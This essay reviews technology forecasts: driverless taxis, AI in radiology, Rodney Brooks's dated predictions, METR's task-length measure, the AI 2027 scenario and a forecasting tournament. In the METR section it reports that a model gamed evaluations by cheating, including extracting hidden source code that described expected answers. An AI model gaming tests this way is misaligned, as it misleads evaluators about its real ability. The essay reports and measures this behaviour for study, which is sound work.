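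The science fiction writers' scores can't be compared directly with Kurzweil's, because most of their predictions had no date. Arb usually estimated the missing dates from the average lead time of the same writer's dated predictions. Kurzweil's errors were often in the dates. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that machine translation in ordinary conversation and live captions on glasses arrived only shortly before 2019, and doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 just by extending trends in translation and speech software. Kurzweil got credit for them because he had allowed twenty years, and he would have got credit for more of his 2009 forecasts if he had left out the year.

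## Driverless cars and AI radiology

Kurzweil expected driverless cars on highways by 2009, but they were still experimental that year. A few years later, computers became much better at recognising what was in photographs, and carmakers, investors and scientists made similar forecasts with more confidence. Some also expected software to replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Both predictions relied on the same trend, the improvement in image recognition.

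### Image recognition after 2012

Researchers measured the trend with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly competition, a program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each photograph. The program's error rate was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

The best error rate fell from about 26 percent in 2011 to about 16 percent in 2012, when three University of Toronto researchers won with *deep learning*, which uses many-layered networks that learn from examples. It was below 4 percent by 2015 and just over 2 percent in 2017, the competition's last year. After practising, one person got about 5 percent wrong on a version of the test.

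Anyone who extended this trend in 2013 would have made a good forecast. The application forecasts also depended on the assumption that image recognition was the main obstacle to a computer doing the job of a driver or a radiologist.

### Driverless forecasts from 2015 to 2019

Engineers grade automated driving by level. A Level 4 car drives itself without needing a person ready to take over, but only in certain places and conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. Most of the forecasts below were for Level 4 or something close to it, though Elon Musk's were more ambitious.

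| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Not achieved by then |
| Ford | 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 |
| BMW | 2016 | A fully automated production car by 2021 | Its 2021 cars needed a driver |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars by 2021 | Nearly all had human drivers |
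| BI Intelligence, analysts | 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 | Depends on the definition |
| McKinsey, consultants | 2016 | Up to 15% of new cars fully autonomous in 2030 | Not yet due |
| General Motors | 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Paid rides began in 2022 and ended in 2023 |
| RethinkX, analysts | 2017 | 95% of US passenger miles in driverless electric taxis by 2030 | Not yet due |
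| Waymo | 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis by 2022, enough for a million trips a day | 4,488 cars of all models in late 2026 |
| Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020, about 30 in Austin in 2025 |

BI Intelligence counted any car as self-driving if it could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from its driver. Cars with good cruise control and lane-keeping might meet that definition, and the forecast could be right. If "self-driving" means that nobody has to drive, the forecast was too high by a factor of many thousands.

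The table is a selection of prominent forecasts, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, has tracked a fixed list of 20 forecasts by executives since 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that none of those had come true by then, even late. He grades strictly and doesn't count a taxi as driverless if the company's staff can give it instructions remotely.

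Under a looser definition, some of these forecasts were late rather than wrong. By 2024 anyone in San Francisco could order a driverless taxi, about five years after the date General Motors had forecast. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, ran the service. General Motors suspended its own service, Cruise, in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and it closed the business the following year. Amazon's Zoox, rather than Ford, operates the kind of taxi without a steering wheel that Ford had forecast.

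Musk's forecasts have been less accurate. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Tesla's driverless taxis all had a human driver on board or in a car close behind. There was also still no privately owned car that could take its owner anywhere, which is what many people in 2015 took "self-driving" to mean.

Nearly all of these forecasts failed first on capability, because no company had a car that could do the job by the stated date. Waymo's forecast of a million trips a day also failed on adoption. Waymo had a working service by 2024, but in March 2026 it was still providing only about 70,000 paid trips a day.

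### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo itself announced 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities, up from 50,000 in May 2024, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. By the end of October it was operating in 15 cities and listed 15 more as "up next", according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The fleet size is more certain because Waymo had to recall all 4,488 of its vehicles in November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

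Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. This was 50 percent more than a year earlier but only about 8 percent above the weekly peak in April, so growth in Waymo's largest market seems to have slowed.

Waymo is still small compared with the business it hopes to replace. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, or 260 million a week, more than 500 times Waymo's March figure. There is also no sign yet of a profit. Alphabet does not publish separate results for Waymo, but the division that contains it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million.

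The RethinkX forecast for 2030 looks unachievable. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven a total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total is less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in one year.

Driverless cars have done much better on safety than on sales. Waymo compares its crashes over those miles, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had on similar streets. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about three compared with 58 for human drivers, and 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury.

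Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it lets other researchers download the data. Earlier versions of the research have passed peer review, according to Quartz (2026). The comparison is still limited because the human figures exclude freeways and deaths are too rare to judge on their own. Americans have only a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

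In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after several had driven into active construction zones, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. But it had paused freeway driving for more than two months earlier in the year, and it had carried out a previous recall over the same kind of mistake.

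Brooks's main objection is the amount of human help the cars get. In January 2026 he wrote that people believed remote staff stepped in every few miles, but California's figures for the third quarter suggest they do so less often. Waymo recorded 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles, or about one every 206 miles. The true rate of help may be higher, because a car could get advice without stopping, but a car that travels 206 miles between such stops is still doing most of the driving. The engineering standard that defines the levels of automation also allows remote advice at Level 4, as long as nobody steers the car remotely. It therefore seems fair to call Waymo's taxis driverless, though they need support staff.

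### Hinton's advice on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three Toronto researchers who won the ImageNet competition in 2012, said at a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although he allowed that it might take ten.

Hospitals continued to hire radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, 4 percent more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates had never been higher. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, though inflation accounted for most of the increase. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*.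 The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that in 2024 Britain had 29 percent fewer radiologists than it needed.

Plenty of AI software was available for radiology. By July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices had about 1,250 entries, more than 950 of them for radiology. A company may sell a listed device for a stated purpose, but the list doesn't show how many hospitals use the device or whether patients do better as a result.

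The best evidence on patients comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group, as is usual in much of Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

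The radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44 percent fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, many of which a better reading might have caught. Results published in January 2026 showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. A difference that small could easily be chance, but the results were enough for the researchers to conclude that the new method was no worse.

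A larger study in Germany, with more than 460,000 women, found a similar pattern outside a trial. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without it, and didn't call back more women for further tests. But they chose when to use AI, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the two groups of women.

These are good results for the software, and they fit what Hinton now says. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most scans together.

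That defence works better for Hinton's claim that software would outperform radiologists at reading images than for his advice to stop training them. The claim was about capability. It was wrong for 2021, but by 2026 it was at least arguable for some narrow tasks, so it is reasonable to call it late. The advice depended on how hospitals would use the software and how many scans they would need, and so far it has been wrong. A student who entered an American radiology programme in 2016 would have finished at about the end of Hinton's five years, during a shortage of radiologists.

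### What image accuracy left out

An average error rate gives little information about rare cases, and driving depends heavily on them. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have a crash involving serious injury about once every 4.8 million miles. To do better, a car must handle situations that may not appear in a test set of ordinary photographs. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision that happened after a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then hid the officer from view.

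Sometimes a rare event affects the whole fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes sent a request for human confirmation first. This confirmation rule had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked junctions.

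Radiology software can perform worse at hospitals that did not supply its training data. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported on software for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but 0.82 on X-rays from elsewhere. The software could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, this helped it score higher in the first test without making it better at detecting pneumonia.

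Both jobs also include work unrelated to recognising images. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting scans. They also supervised examinations, advised other doctors and taught. A taxi driver closes a door that a passenger has left open, but Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for such small jobs. It also needs people to clean and charge the cars.

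Someone must also take responsibility for mistakes. A radiologist signs the report and can be sued over it, so a hospital that removes the radiologist has to decide who takes that risk. Most of the radiology software on sale only assists a doctor, which avoids the question. A driverless taxi company can't avoid it, and Cruise shows how one badly handled accident can end a business that has a working product. Regulators had accused the company of withholding part of what happened.

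Whether insurers pay for a medical product can affect its adoption more than its accuracy does. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra in 2002 for an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. By 2012 American clinics were using it for more than four-fifths of digital screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues compared radiologists' results with and without the software and reported in 2015 that they had found no improvement in accuracy. A product that works well can equally fail to spread if nobody will pay for it.

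Demand is the hardest of these to forecast, because it depends partly on the technology. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could work faster, but doctors ordered more scans. The number of scans per insured patient rose by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, according to Mousa. If AI makes each scan cheaper to read, doctors could again order more of them, and hospitals might need as many radiologists as before.

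In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than the number of riders, but Waymo may also have been preparing for new areas or recovering from the freeway pause. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions of 2018

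Brooks thought the forecasts of the mid-2010s were far too optimistic. On 1 January 2018 he published his own predictions, with dates, about cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. He had worked in AI and robotics for more than forty years, so his record is a fair test of whether a cautious expert can forecast applications better than the people selling them.

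Most of his predictions use the label NET, for "no earlier than". "NET 2028" means that the event will not happen before 2028, so the prediction is still correct if the event never happens. A few predictions also have a latest date. The table lists some of the main predictions.

| Prediction | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities |
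| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Close to this in San Francisco since 2024, with remote help |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 to 2031 | No known plans |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
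| A conversational agent with long-term memory in wide use | 2025 | Too optimistic, in Brooks's judgment |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house | NET 2025 | None, according to Brooks |

Brooks concludes that his predictions "held up pretty well", though they were a little too optimistic overall. That is impressive compared with the executives, whose 18 predictions all failed. He correctly predicted that large numbers of driverless taxis would take much longer to arrive than the industry claimed, at a time when many readers thought he was a pessimist.

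But Brooks set himself an easier task. Of the 18 predictions in his table on cars, only one gives a date by which something will happen. Someone who predicted that nothing in the table would ever happen would have scored about as well so far. The same problem affects Caplan's winning bets against dramatic change. Brooks has shown that he can tell when a product is not close, which would have saved investors a lot of money, but his record contains little evidence that he can tell when one will arrive.

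He also grades his own predictions, and he seems too lenient on one. In 2018 he predicted that there would be no driverless taxi service with free choice of destination before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He still doesn't count the prediction as a miss, because of the remote staff, and puts it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but not in the way companies had promised.

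In his mid-2026 review, however, Brooks relaxed the rule for his 50-city prediction by counting services with remote staff. To his credit, he did this to make that prediction harder to get right. But if Waymo's service counts as driverless for that prediction, it should also count for his 2032 prediction, which required service in only one city. The 2032 prediction was then clearly wrong. It was too pessimistic by at least eight years, an error as large as many of those he criticises.

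Brooks's record on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is also mixed. When he asks himself whether he saw them coming, he answers "No and yes." He had predicted that the "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research already published. ChatGPT became famous at the start of that period, and the key paper behind it dates from 2017. But Brooks admits he had no idea it would be language models, and even at the start of 2023 he thought it might instead be an approach combining neural networks with logical rules.

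A stricter grader might not give him the point, because he predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and language models are deep learning on a much larger scale. In 2018 he also expected newspapers to run stories by 2020 saying that the era of deep learning was over. His AI table has no predictions about software that writes essays or computer programs, so missing the biggest change in the field during those eight years does not lower his score.

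Brooks may have graded himself too harshly on another prediction. He had expected conversational agents with long-term memory to be in wide use by 2025, and in 2026 he marked this as too optimistic because language models have no memory beyond their current input. By then, companies had let their chatbots store notes from conversations and use them in later ones. That falls short of the continuous learning Brooks had in mind, but a grader going only by his original wording might call the prediction nearly right.

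Brooks's 50-city prediction is the next important one to fall due, and he will probably be right. He considers it settled because Waymo would have to go from ten cities at the end of 2026 to 50 by the end of 2027. Waymo had already reached 15 by October, three times as many as a year earlier, and another year of slightly faster growth would take it to 50. But all 15 of the cities it lists as next would bring the total to only 30, and the company first has to get its cars back on the freeways.

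## AI task length and the AI 2027 scenario

When Brooks made his predictions in 2018, nobody had a good way to measure AI's general progress. Researchers relied on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions, but a benchmark stops being useful once new systems get nearly everything right, as happened with ImageNet. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, has since tried to measure progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Its measure gives forecasters a platform trend for AI that has enough history for a first test.

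### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them, timed the attempts, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Picking out a particular kind of file from a list of four takes about three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

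Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times, using tools that let it run programs and see the results. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. AI systems pass short tasks more often than long ones, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and METR estimates h and β separately for each system. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the length of task that the system should complete half the time. METR calls this the system's 50% *time horizon*. The other number, β, measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the curve gives:

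- **A 15-minute task:** odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent
- **A one-hour task:** even odds, or 50 percent
- **A four-hour task:** odds of 1 to 4, or 20 percent

This system's 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, addresses common misunderstandings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of roughly that length it passed about a third of the tasks every time and failed another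 third every time.

The people METR timed were also new to the projects they worked on. On a piece of METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix the same problems. A task that METR counts as one hour might therefore take a few minutes for someone who knows the code.

### Testing the original trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of each leading system against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, because o3 came out shortly after the first version appeared in March 2025.

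A simple test starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025 and which had a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 346 days later:

- Number of doublings: 346 / 207 = 1.67
- Forecast horizon: 60 × 2^1.67, or about 190 minutes
- Horizon METR measured: 719 minutes

The forecast was too low by a factor of about 3.8. On the original trend, systems would have reached 719 minutes in March 2027, so progress was about 13 months ahead of the forecast.

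The three numbers in this test come from different versions of METR's analysis. The 207 days come from the original 170 tasks, and the 60 minutes come from Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The 719 minutes also come from the new set, but were calculated after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20 percent.

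These changes probably don't explain most of the miss. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. If they raised Opus 4.6's by as much, the old tasks would have given it about 460 minutes, still more than twice the forecast. Leaving out the tasks published online gives 431 minutes, also more than twice the forecast, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so the true horizon could be closer to two times the forecast than to four.

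The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting year.

| Analysis | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, revised version | From 2019 | 207 days |
| METR, new tasks plus old results for early systems | From 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, new tasks | From 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, new tasks | From 2024 | 89 days |

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months, close to the 131-day estimate. Task length grows about 3.4-fold a year if it doubles every 207 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

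Kwa and colleagues had noticed that progress might have sped up in 2024. They had little confidence in the faster rate, which was reasonable at the time because it rested on only seven systems. Forecasters close to the data later also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee explains that the older trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month after making her own software engineering forecasts, she thought they were much too conservative.

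Forecasters who predicted clock speeds in 2001 extended a trend that was about to slow down, while anyone who extended METR's task-length trend in early 2025 was extending one that was about to speed up. In both cases the past data gave a poor estimate of the future rate, although the AI forecast at least got the direction and rough scale right.

### Why METR's measure reached its ceiling

METR's tasks are now too easy for the best systems. The set contains no task longer than 30 hours and only 31 that take eight hours or more. METR has measured human completion times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR needs tasks that a system fails fairly often to locate the 50 percent point, and few were left by early 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its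 chart but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near the ceiling, the fitted curve can give strange results. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

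OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June 2026. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
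| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval runs from less than two days of work to more than five years. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, but a system that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the lowest figure could be too low.

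METR has since moved towards other tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five difficult tasks, mainly to see whether it would greatly speed up AI research. Two months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided a wider update. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

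The measure's scale is uneven even within its range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analyzed 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they estimated the systems' ability without converting it into human time, the results closely followed METR's original line. But nobody knows whether the same relation between human time and difficulty holds for tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours.

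### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like METR's measure, the index uses *item-response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch doesn't tie its scores to an outside unit such as hours of human work. This lets the index combine very different tests, but a score of 150 has no obvious everyday meaning.

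The index has risen more steadily than time horizons. Epoch estimates that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt. OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's estimate for the period since 2023. Some agreement is to be expected, because the rule comes from systems that METR had already measured.

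A steady index can also hide a change within one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on nearly three months of access to Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number.

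Naam's explanation is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would speed up Anthropic's progress without moving the overall frontier much. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A composite score also does not show which tasks a system can do. OpenAI reported that its AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs its researchers gave them in monitoring the training of models, but at 25 percent of those in writing the code that runs finished models. Product forecasters would need to know which of these jobs a product depends on, much as forecasters of driverless cars needed to know more than the average error rate on photographs.

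Both measures also favour work that software can grade. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes this point about METR's tasks. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, works best when a computer can check the answer. AI systems may therefore improve fastest on the kinds of task that are easiest to measure.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

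Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, has tried to forecast events as well as scores. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay describing how AI might develop each year from 2022 to 2026. He and his later co-authors say it correctly predicted $100 million training runs, American restrictions on chip exports, and systems that improve their answers by reasoning for longer.

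These are impressive predictions for 2021, and they go beyond extending a trend. Others were less accurate. Kokotajlo expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at a high human level in 2022. He also expected AI-driven censorship and propaganda to divide the internet into separate territories, which has happened much less than he thought. The essay became well known partly because so much of it came true, so its success can't show how often such scenarios turn out to be accurate.

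*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is much more detailed. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over more and more of the work of developing better AI. Its authors offered it as one plausible course of events, and some expected slower progress. They also included numerical predictions for 2025 that people could check within months.

In early 2026 the authors graded those predictions. They estimated that the quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which means a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 and a half months. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They later revised the 65 percent figure upward.

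Authors grading their own work may be lenient, as Brooks was about driverless taxis, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues concluded that their numbers had been too high. The average pace of 65 percent still depends on how they combined very different quantities, and individual forecasts may have been late by different amounts.

### Checking individual predictions

One forecast in *AI 2027* was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, would reach 85 percent by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64 percent when the scenario came out. When Aaron Staley checked the forecast that August, in a forum thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, the score had risen to about 75 percent, roughly half of the forecast gain.

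Another commenter in the thread looked at the 80% time horizon. A graph published with the scenario showed it reaching four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was only 25 minutes in August. The commenter doubted that a system with a horizon eight times longer would appear that year. None did, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about an hour in February 2026. But Naam's version of METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview reaching four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the graph had forecast.

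The simple trend is a useful baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was probably 10 to 15 minutes in February 2025, based on the usual gap between 50% and 80% horizons. At the original growth rate, the best system would have reached about 30 to 45 minutes by the end of the year. The horizon Opus 4.6 achieved soon afterwards was closer to that than to the scenario's four hours, so the scenario was too fast over the first nine months. Over the full first year, however, the old trend was too slow, and by the spring its estimate was too low by a factor of four or more.

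*AI 2027* did better with its general description of 2025. It predicted that AI personal assistants would be impressive in demonstrations but too unreliable for most people, while specialised agents would start to change how programmers worked. This was reasonably accurate, but it was an easier forecast than it sounds because companies were already selling both kinds of agent when the scenario was published.

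AI 2027 therefore runs against the general pattern, because progress on the quantities it forecast was slower than predicted, while its descriptions of products and uses mostly held up. But the quantitative predictions could be graded more strictly. A benchmark score of 75 percent clearly falls short of a predicted 85, whereas many levels of performance fit a description such as "unreliable". The predictions were also made less than a year ahead, too short a time for most of the problems that delayed driverless cars and AI radiology to appear. And AI 2027 assumed that growth would itself speed up, so its quantitative predictions were not ordinary trend forecasts.

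AI may be speeding up AI research sooner than *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario has OpenBrain using AI to improve its algorithms 50 percent faster in early 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues from METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic that reality is several months ahead of that timeline. He says METR's own staff had not expected a substantial speed-up.

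The two figures measure different things, though. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, and some of the increase may have had other causes. The scenario's figure compares a company that uses AI with the same company without it. METR also thought the real speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and the lower end would put Anthropic behind the fictional company.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

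Naam disagrees with thezvi about how close the scenario is to reality. He argues that METR's chart and *AI 2027* both greatly overestimate what AI can do in ordinary research, based on figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' use of AI. By his calculation, AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

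Extending METR's trend with Epoch's index gives an 80% time horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too long by the same standard.

Some of this gap arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, so a job that takes them 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors several hours. Naam accepts that the difference could be as much as tenfold, and he notes that *AI 2027* predicted a difference between benchmark times and real times. With a tenfold adjustment, METR's extended trend would still be three or four times too high, and the scenario more than ten times too high.

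Naam also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's results on longer tasks look better. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these two pairs of figures gives a rough idea of both horizons:

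| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents could sometimes finish much longer tasks than before, but they were not much more reliable on short ones. That would explain why Naam and his opponents reach such different conclusions about the same period. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

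The calculation uses only two success rates for each month, and its 80% figures lie far outside the range of those tasks. However, the October figure matches the 16 minutes that Naam calculated from more detailed data. Every comparison over time is also uncertain because, as OpenAI warns, its researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work as the models improved. If they assigned harder jobs, the success rates would understate the progress.

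## Expert panels and superforecasters on AI benchmarks

Some of the people who work at METR or wrote *AI 2027* misjudged the pace of AI, even though they study it for a living. Larger panels have attempted similar forecasts, sometimes for prize money. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one of the largest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022.

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were either experts on threats such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, or *superforecasters*, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but another account reverses the two numbers.

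Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they competed in teams for money, and the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The arguments had little effect on forecasts for the long-range questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither the experts nor the superforecasters had changed the other group's views much.

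By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. The institute graded them and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

| Question | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
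| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

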